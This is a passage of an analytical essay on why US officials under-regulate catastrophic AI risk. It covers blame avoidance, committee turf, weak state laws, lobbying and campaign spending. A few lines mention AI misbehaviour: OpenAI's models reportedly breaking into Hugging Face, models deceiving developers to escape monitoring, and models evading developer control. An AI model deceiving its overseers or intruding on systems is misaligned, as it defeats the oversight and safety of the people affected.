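Regulation may be riskier for politicians than spending. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* used federal disaster declarations from 1989 to 2014 and found that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation in the year after a hurricane hit their district. This shift was associated with losing votes in later elections. Most of the members who shifted held safe seats, so they could lose votes without losing office. The result is a correlation, and environmental regulation divides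 the parties much more than levees do, but it is still a reason not to assume that people who support prevention in general will vote for whoever imposes it.

Voters can also keep supporting prevention after it stops feeling urgent. In late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The drop looks steeper than it was because the first survey counted two priorities and the second only one. Other problems had become more pressing, but few residents are likely to have stopped wanting working levees.

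### Support for AI rules is not the same as priority

Americans broadly support rules for AI. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question combined safety with data security, so some of the 80% may have been thinking about privacy rather than catastrophe. Few respondents would also expect slower development to hurt them personally.

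Officials may still have little reason to act on such a lopsided result. Suppose a candidate backs a strict AI law, and 1% of the law's supporters switch their vote to that candidate. If 80% of voters support the law, the candidate gains 0.8% of the electorate. If 9% oppose it and 10% of them switch away, the candidate loses 0.9%. The candidate would then lose votes overall, even though supporters outnumber opponents almost nine to one. These switching rates are invented, but they show why polls need to measure how much people care as well as which side they take.

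The headline "56% Cite AI in Vote", on a page from EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026), is weak evidence that AI is a major electoral issue, because people can cite AI alongside the economy, immigration and many other concerns. Asking them to choose their most important issue, or to say whether they would abandon their usual party over AI, would give a better idea of its priority.

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called the midterm elections of November 2026 "the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race". Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to AI data centres helped shape key races. Most of the Republicans backed by AI-funded campaign groups lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

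Yet the results are weak evidence of how voters rank AI, because so much else favoured the Democrats. Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned about the economy. They preferred the Democrats on that issue and on almost every other except immigration. According to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), the AP Voter Poll, a survey of voters in all 50 states, found that most seemed exhausted and exasperated by President Trump. Many Republicans would have lost that year whatever they or their donors thought about AI. A fairer test would compare candidates of the same party, in similar districts, who took different positions on AI rules.

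Anger about data centres is also a poor guide to demand for safety rules. People who live near a data centre may worry about noise, water or their electricity bills. A member of Congress could satisfy them by making the company pay for its own power lines, which would not make its AI models safer. Blocking enough data centres could slow AI development as a side effect, but companies could also build them elsewhere. The midterms resemble Healy and Malhotra's results in that voters seem to have responded to something visible that affected them personally.

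AI rules have one political advantage over levees. Companies pay most of the cost of testing and reporting, so officials can support these rules without raising taxes or cutting other programmes. This may help explain why the Illinois House passed its AI safety bill unanimously. But when every member votes the same way, voters can't use the issue to choose between them, so members gain little from their vote.

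The evidence therefore suggests that most voters would accept stronger AI rules, but few would vote for a candidate because of them. An official who expects neither reward nor punishment from the public can act on principle, but can also listen to the people who care most about the outcome, including the companies that would have to follow the rules.

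## Blame avoidance and divided responsibility in government

Officials who expect no reward from voters for dealing with AI risk still have careers to protect, and one visible mistake can end a career. Blame avoidance means choosing the option least likely to bring personal blame, even if another would do more good. For an official facing a possible AI catastrophe, that option is often to do nothing or to make the decision someone else's responsibility.

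### How officials avoid blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the American political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. A rule that costs one voter $100 and saves another $100 will therefore anger the first more than it pleases the second, and the politician will lose support.

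Politicians try to avoid blame by keeping awkward questions off the agenda, passing decisions to other people, finding a scapegoat, or joining the popular side once they can tell which it is. They may even give up powers that could win them praise. For example, Congress used to vote on each increase in Social Security pensions. Since 1975 pensions have risen automatically with prices, so legislators get little credit for the yearly increase or blame for its size.

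In *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood, a British scholar of government, sorts blame-avoidance strategies by what the official changes. Some concern presentation, as when a minister stays out of sight or releases bad news on a busy day. Others concern the organisation. An official can delegate a risky task, share it with another department or hire a contractor, so that formal responsibility lies elsewhere when something goes wrong. Officials can also choose procedures that protect them, such as a checklist that leaves no room for personal judgment. A doctor does much the same by ordering an unnecessary scan because the guidelines allow it.

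Hood thinks blame can be useful, since a public argument over who was responsible for a problem can help settle who should handle it in future. But much blame avoidance happens before anything has gone wrong. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish this anticipatory blame avoidance from the reactive kind that follows a scandal. The anticipatory kind matters more for catastrophic AI risk, because it affects who has the authority to act before the harm occurs.

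Research suggests that public managers have good reason to be defensive. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes a study by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan in which elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor results. Managers who publish their results can therefore expect blame for bad ones and little credit for good ones.

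### False alarms and missed dangers

A regulator deciding whether to stop a product can err by stopping a safe one or by allowing a harmful one. More evidence can reduce the risk of both errors, but with the evidence available at the time, reducing the risk of one usually increases the risk of the other.

Suppose an official must decide whether to stop the release of a new AI model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Stopping a safe model would do the public 5 units of harm, and releasing a dangerous one would do 100. If the official stops the release, the expected harm is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. If the official allows it, the expected harm is 0.1 × 100, or 10, so the public is better off if the official stops it.

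Now suppose that the official's blame is in proportion to the harm, but that a missed danger has only a 20% chance of being traced to this official. The expected blame for letting the model through is then 0.1 × 100 × 0.2, or 2, compared with 4.5 for stopping it. An official who cared only about blame would let it through. More generally, such an official acts only when:

p × q × M > (1 − p) × F

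Here p is the chance that the danger is real, M is the blame for missing it, q is the chance that this blame reaches the official, and F is the blame for a false alarm. In the example, the official would act only if q were above 45%.

Drug approval is the standard example of a bias in the other direction. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. If an approved drug kills people, their families know what happened and investigators know who signed the approval, but patients who die while the agency delays a good drug may never learn that it could have saved them.

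Political rewards have often favoured caution in approving drugs. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. In 1974 the agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, though committees had held more hearings on approvals than he could count. This bias can change when people harmed by delay organise. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency gave patients with deadly diseases faster access to experimental drugs.

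The fear of blame that makes drug reviewers cautious can make AI officials permissive. If officials do nothing, the law keeps a new drug off the market but allows an AI model to be sold. To stop the sale, an official would have to find the legal power, use it against a large company and defend the decision to investors, customers and members of Congress. Even if the decision was right, critics could call it a false alarm. If the official did nothing and a disaster followed, no signed approval would connect the official to it.

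A large AI disaster, however, would bring inquiries into who had ignored the warnings, and officials who expect to be in office when it happens have reason to fear them. In the formula, M could be large enough to outweigh a small q. Blame avoidance should therefore lead to inaction mainly where officials think the danger is unlikely, far off or another department's responsibility.

### When many people contribute

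The more people take part in a decision, the less likely anyone is to be blamed for it. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson would judge officials by what each of them did, what they knew and whether they could have acted otherwise. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because this punishes people for things they could not have known or controlled, and soon becomes a ritual in which ministers say they take responsibility but stay in office. Blaming everyone equally is also unfair, in Thompson's view, because it treats a clerk who objected to a decision the same as the director who insisted on it. By Thompson's standard, officials cannot escape responsibility just by showing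 that someone else would have done the same, an excuse that AI developers also use.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of divided responsibility to computing in 1996. One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all played a part. Nissenbaum added that people also avoid responsibility for software by treating bugs as inevitable or blaming the computer as if it had made the decision, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Blaming the computer is more tempting with an AI agent, because the agent does choose actions that nobody specified.

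The German sociologist Ulrich Beck looked at the rules by which courts and agencies assign responsibility. He used the phrase "organized irresponsibility" for institutions that each follow their rules correctly but together leave no one responsible for a danger. His example was a German lead-crystal factory whose dust visibly fell on the surrounding town. The case against the factory was weak because nearby glassworks emitted the same pollutants and the law required proof of which one had caused the damage. Each polluter was therefore less likely to be punished when there were more of them. Thompson's questions would not help here, because even knowing exactly what each manager did would not give the court the proof it required.

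In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the British writer Dan Davies describes how organisations, sometimes deliberately, leave no one responsible for a decision. An "accountability sink" is a rule or procedure that determines a decision in place of a person, so that the people it harms cannot reach anyone able to change it. In one of Davies's examples, staff of the airline KLM killed 440 squirrels in a shredder at Amsterdam's airport in 1999 because the animals' import papers were missing. The staff were following instructions, and the people who wrote those instructions had not anticipated such a case. Davies is less concerned with punishment than with feedback, because an organisation will keep repeating a mistake if complaints never reach someone with the power to change the rule.

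AI governance leaves plenty of room for blame avoidance. If a developer's safety policy permits a release when certain test scores are low enough, staff who release a dangerous model can say that it passed, and the people who chose the tests can say that they never approved that particular model. A fixed rule is still useful because it can stop an executive from approving a favourite product without proper scrutiny, but someone has to be responsible for the rule itself.

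### Committees and agencies in Washington

Congress divides its work among committees, and AI is relevant to nearly all of them. In a single week in May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, the Senate Homeland Security committee and a House Judiciary subcommittee all held hearings on AI, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023). Three and a half years later, Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, relayed a New York Times report that turf fights between committees were still slowing bills down.

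Members of Congress compete to lead hearings on AI because hearings bring attention at little risk. A committee chair can question a company head on television without becoming responsible for whether that company's next model is safe, and nobody in Congress is competing for that responsibility. Blame avoidance alone does not explain this competition, since politicians who fear blame should be trying to get rid of the subject.

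Faisal also overstates the case by saying that turf, rather than policy, blocks a law. The party leaders in the House disagreed in September 2026 about whether regulating AI was Congress's job at all. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson called on the leading companies to regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," Johnson said, adding that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately. Johnson's position could reflect either passing the buck, as Weaver describes it, or a sincere belief in small government.

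Some senators want a single committee to take charge. Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee with the power to summon executives and demand their records. John Hickenlooper supported the idea in a letter released on 19 November, complaining that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The letter says the new committee could "complement" the existing ones, so it would divide responsibility further unless they gave up some of their authority. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. It urged Congress to create one main overseer in each chamber, but Congress largely ignored the advice.

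The closest thing the federal government has to an AI safety inspector is a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Some agencies still use the old term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

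The centre has little power. Companies take part in its tests voluntarily. Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) that its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, builds agreement on technical standards and is not a regulator. The centre receives $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) puts the FDA's spending on drug oversight at $2.1 billion, which is about 210 times the centre's funding.

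It is also unclear who runs the centre. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute has since also been acting director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had meanwhile invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In October the administration planned to have three senior staff report to those two officials. That month President Trump also made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, his "AI czar" to coordinate federal work on AI.

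If the centre failed to notice a dangerous ability in a model, Congress could reasonably question any of these five people. Lutnick's department houses the centre, Kratsios and Cairncross help to manage it, the acting director signs its paperwork and Clayton coordinates all of it. Each could truthfully say that others shared the job, and could add that the company was free to release the model anyway.

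Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Moving the staff might also reduce the number of people in charge, which would help if one of them then had to answer for the results. However, the centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It may have stopped to avoid the lopsided blame that Nielsen and Moynihan found, or for good security reasons, but without the reports outsiders cannot judge the centre or the AI systems.

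A bill that Senator Hickenlooper's office announced in February 2026 would establish the centre in law. That would make it harder for a president to rename, move or close the centre, and Congress could check its work against a fixed set of duties. The tests would still be voluntary.

The advantage of divided authority is that no single person can block everything. California, New York and Illinois passed their own AI laws while Congress did nothing, and a federal agency with all the authority would give lobbyists a single target. Overlap does little harm when each body can act alone. The problem in Washington is that many bodies can hold a hearing or issue a statement on a dangerous model, but none has a duty to decide whether it should be released.

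### Each side trusts the other

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, describe a similar gap between government and industry in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that policymakers they meet in Washington often think AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry regularly tell the pair that regulation will fix the problem. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk of human extinction "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the danger grew.

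Two campaigners gathered these impressions in private meetings before September 2025, and nobody has tested them with a survey. Some are now out of date. Hickenlooper, for example, shows no confidence in his letter that the companies are in control. But when Johnson appealed to the companies, their leaders had just publicly warned of the danger and asked for government action, so each side was openly asking the other to go first.

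This trust can make everyone less careful. Suppose an engineer normally catches 90% of dangerous faults, and an inspector catches 90% of the rest. Together they miss 1%. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only half, they miss 25%, which is worse than either working carefully alone.

### What the three state laws require

The state laws are the main attempt so far to give named organisations specific duties. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors, protect their models from theft and respond to incidents. They must follow the framework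 and explain any important change to it within 30 days.

The law lets each company decide what its framework contains. Suppose one developer promises an outside test before every release and skips one, while another promises only to consider outside tests and never runs any. Only the first has broken the law. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise less, which is the kind of blame avoidance Hood describes. Public criticism of weak frameworks and the law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk both work against this.

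Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in under this law only if its models had also deceived the company in that way.

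Whistleblower protection addresses the problem of many hands most directly, because an employee may know who made a decision. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to regulators or their employer. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter. Executives who receive a report can no longer claim they didn't know. But the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts and so might not protect a report about a model that is dangerous but legal.

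The California Attorney General enforces SB 53, but fines are limited to $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue even for a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further, requiring yearly outside audits, the ability to shut a model down, and penalties linked to the cost of training it, according to the law firm ZwillGen. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to allow time for enough auditors to set up in business, according to an Assembly analysis, but the final law dropped this requirement.

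New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so New York has a named body to question if supervision fails. The act has no whistleblower protection of its own, so employees depend on the state's general labour law.

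Illinois's SB 315 also requires published frameworks and incident reports, and adds the yearly independent audits that California left out. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, which neither a published document nor a $1 million fine can establish. The value of these audits will depend largely on how independent the auditors are in practice. Enron's auditor was a separate firm, but it earned large consulting fees from Enron and had reason not to upset its client.

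### Where nobody has to answer

None of these duties requires an official to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. After a catastrophe in California, the developer could say that it had followed its framework, the Office of Emergency Services could say that it had reviewed the reports it received, and the Attorney General could say that nobody had broken the law. All three statements could be true, as in Beck's account of the glassworks.

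The public would also find it hard to check whether officials had done their jobs. Incident reports in California are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but with the companies' names removed. The office must review each report from a developer, but the law sets no deadline and no consequence for ignoring a warning. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but is not required to.

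There is a good argument for some of this secrecy. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that gives them some protection from punishment, and they report more because of it. But aviation also has a separate board that investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings, including the airline's name. The state AI laws provide for confidential reporting but not for a similar board that publishes its findings.

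Proposals to close these gaps were circulating by late 2026. According to Kornbluh, an expert report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers and that the state have the power to order a dangerous model shut down. Someone would then have to decide whether to use that power, and could later be asked to explain a decision not to use it.

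Kornbluh also suggests a way to make delay a problem for officials, borrowed from hazardous waste law. In 1984 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency a series of deadlines for setting treatment standards. If the agency missed them, a ban on dumping the waste on land would take effect automatically. Companies that might otherwise have welcomed delay now needed the agency to finish. An AI law could similarly bar the release of the most powerful models without outside testing if an agency had not published its own standards by a set date. Companies would complain at once about a late regulator, and they are much better at making themselves heard than the possible victims of a future catastrophe. But such a law would also bring some of the FDA's bias towards caution, including delays to models that turn out to be safe and useful.

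## Company influence on the rules: lobbying, campaign money and financial ties

Policymakers hear more from companies than from the possible victims of a catastrophe, partly because there are so few companies. The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake can have more influence than a much larger public.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 330 million Americans. The public would gain $3.3 billion, and the companies would lose $1 billion. If one company could cut the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points with $20 million of lobbying, it would save $40 million on average, twice what it spent, even if the other four contributed nothing. A citizen who gave $10 to support the rule would spend as much as the rule is worth to them and make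 no noticeable difference to its chances. If the rule passed anyway, they would get the same benefit without having contributed.

Olson's argument applies even to catastrophic risk, where each citizen has a large stake, because one person can change so little. By Charles Jones's figures, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. But if a donation added one in 100 million to the chance of passing a law that removed this risk, it would be worth only a tenth of a cent to the donor.

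The argument also helps explain why the industry loses votes on data centres. People who live near a planned data centre are also a small group with a lot at stake, so they have good reason to organise. In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

### How companies reach officials

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry rather than the public. It doesn't require bribery, and officials may not notice it happening. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies might capture American regulation. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying, ten named influence over academics, and nine named control of the information that officials rely on. Seven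 named influence over the press, and seven named the industry's prestige. The interviews collected opinions rather than measurements, and took place before AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on elections.

Lobbying is the easiest channel to measure because federal law requires companies to report what they spend. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

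In the second quarter, Meta spent nearly $6 million on lobbying, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The newer companies are catching up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

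These totals measure companies' effort to influence policy, and much of that effort has little to do with catastrophic risk. For example, Nvidia cares about export controls on chips, and Meta cares about rules for social media. A company can also lobby for stricter rules.

Companies also supply expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know much more than their regulators. Officials who know they don't understand the technology ask people who do, many of whom work for the companies. The small federal testing centre can do little to check their answers.

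Older research suggests that agencies listen to business more than to others. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 proposed federal rules. Agencies tended to change the final rules in the direction businesses had asked for, but not in the direction other groups had. This could be regulatory capture, or businesses may have sent in better evidence.

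People who move between government and industry take knowledge and contacts with them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. Such moves can be useful because a testing institute needs people who have built models. But an official who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to anger it, and former officials' contacts are valuable apart from their expertise. A 2012 study by Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists presumably knew as much about policy as before, so their clients must have been paying partly for access.

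Officials may also own shares in the companies they oversee. If a safety rule would lower a company's share price by 5%, an official with $1 million of its shares would lose $50,000 if the rule took effect. A criminal statute bars executive branch officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but their superiors can waive it when they judge the interest too small to matter. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 449 AI-related investments held by David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI. Sacks had ethics waivers, and a spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. The STOCK Act of 2012 requires members of Congress to disclose larger trades promptly but does not stop them from owning shares in companies they regulate. Such holdings give officials a motive to oppose rules that would lower share prices, but researchers can rarely show that the holdings changed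 a decision.

### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Meta put $45 million into a group that fights state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

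Most of the campaign fights over Congress involved two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. The figures below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First* pages in its tracker, Tech Influence Watch. The *Public First* page predates the election, so its total is probably a little low.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Anthropic and some of its employees |
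| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Election spending | $37.6 million on 50 races | $23.3 million on 14 races |
| Largest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The side that spent more lost, so the race is poor evidence that money decides elections.

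Leading the Future then avoided close races. In late October, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most the network spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

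Earlier results had looked much better for the donors. In March, three Republicans backed by Leading the Future won their primaries in safe seats, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). President Trump had endorsed one of them, Jessica Steinmann. Another, Chris Gober, benefited from about $372,000 of advertising that called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026), so voters who liked it were not endorsing the network's views on AI.

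A donor can achieve a high success rate by backing likely winners. Suppose a super PAC backs 50 candidates, of whom 45 would have won anyway, and its money enables one of the other five to win. It can claim to have won 92% of its races, although it changed only one result. Real spending shows a similar pattern. White, in *Election results*, examined AI and cryptocurrency groups' spending on primaries for 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the money was spent on the winning side. Much of the rest presumably went into a few hard-fought races.

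The economist Steven Levitt tried to separate the effect of money from the effect of candidate quality by comparing elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. His 1994 study found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a House candidate at most about a third of a percentage point of the vote. Money may matter more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and can't rely on party labels.

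Campaign spending can influence laws without changing who wins elections. Leading the Future copied the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024, partly to punish candidates hostile to the industry. A member of Congress who saw what happened to Bores may decide to leave AI to someone else, and that decision wouldn't show up in any election result. Spending on safe seats may also make future members more willing to listen, although this doesn't guarantee their votes. Most citizens never get a meeting with a senior congressional official, but in an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, congressional offices were three to four times more likely to offer one when they knew that the people asking were donors.

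### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. It required audits and a way to shut models down. Developers also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The Attorney General could sue if a developer failed to take that care and harm followed or was imminent.

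OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Others, not all of them companies, feared that developers would stop publishing open models if they might be liable for what strangers did with modified copies. Several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred employees of AI companies supported it.

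After Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, legislators dropped a planned state agency and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both chambers passed it by wide margins.

Governor Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions.

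The argument about size cannot fully explain the veto, because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 did, however, leave out the parts of SB 1047 that would have cost companies the most. Industry influence could explain this, but Newsom may also have sincerely wanted a lighter law, or followed the experts he asked for advice after the veto, whose report emphasised transparency. Some companies had told California to leave the matter to Congress, but two years later there was still no federal law for them to follow.

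### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

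*Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) noted that the bill would let a federal judge, rather than an agency, decide whether to halt a model, and would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim argued that Anthropic's bill might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are today, and that passing it could use up Congress's willingness to act.

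The word "imminent" is the main weakness. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $10 billion, ten times the bill's threshold. But a judge could reasonably decide that a 1% chance of damage, perhaps years away, is not an imminent risk. Like Enron's auditor, evaluators paid by developers would also have reason not to upset their clients, even if no single fee depended on a favourable report.

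Anthropic said that the draft contained the "sensible policies" it had advocated publicly since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had wanted those ideas as a bill, and that the text left out some of what the company hoped would become law. Some of its ideas, such as Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development, were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people who circulate a bill are understood to be stating what they want, so a weak draft lowers the starting point for negotiation. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company promised to revise the bill and admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

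Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because a legislator who hears that a company known for caution would accept these terms has little reason to demand stricter ones. But the document was a discussion draft, and Anthropic's response to the criticism will be better evidence of what it wants.

### What companies get from preemption

In these negotiations, companies offer to accept federal duties if Congress overrides state laws. A single national standard would spare them from following different rules in different states and prevent states from passing stricter laws later. Protection from stricter future laws may be worth more to them than relief from the present ones, whose fines are small.

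The public's loss would depend on the federal law. Congress could set minimum standards that states may exceed, or it could bar states from going further. If it barred them, a strict federal standard could be safer than three disclosure laws, but a weak one would leave the country worse protected, and Congress might take years to correct it.

In return for preemption, a Senate draft from September 2026 would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to appeal in court (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. OpenAI was the most supportive company (Gold and Wu 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*), while Anthropic, Democrats and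 safety groups feared that the industry would end up policing itself. A month later, critics made much the same complaint about Anthropic's own draft.

The two campaign networks also disagree less about preemption than their attacks on each other suggest. When Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind Public First, it said the group opposed freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The two networks could therefore compromise on preemption if the federal safeguards are good enough.

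### Why would companies ask for regulation?

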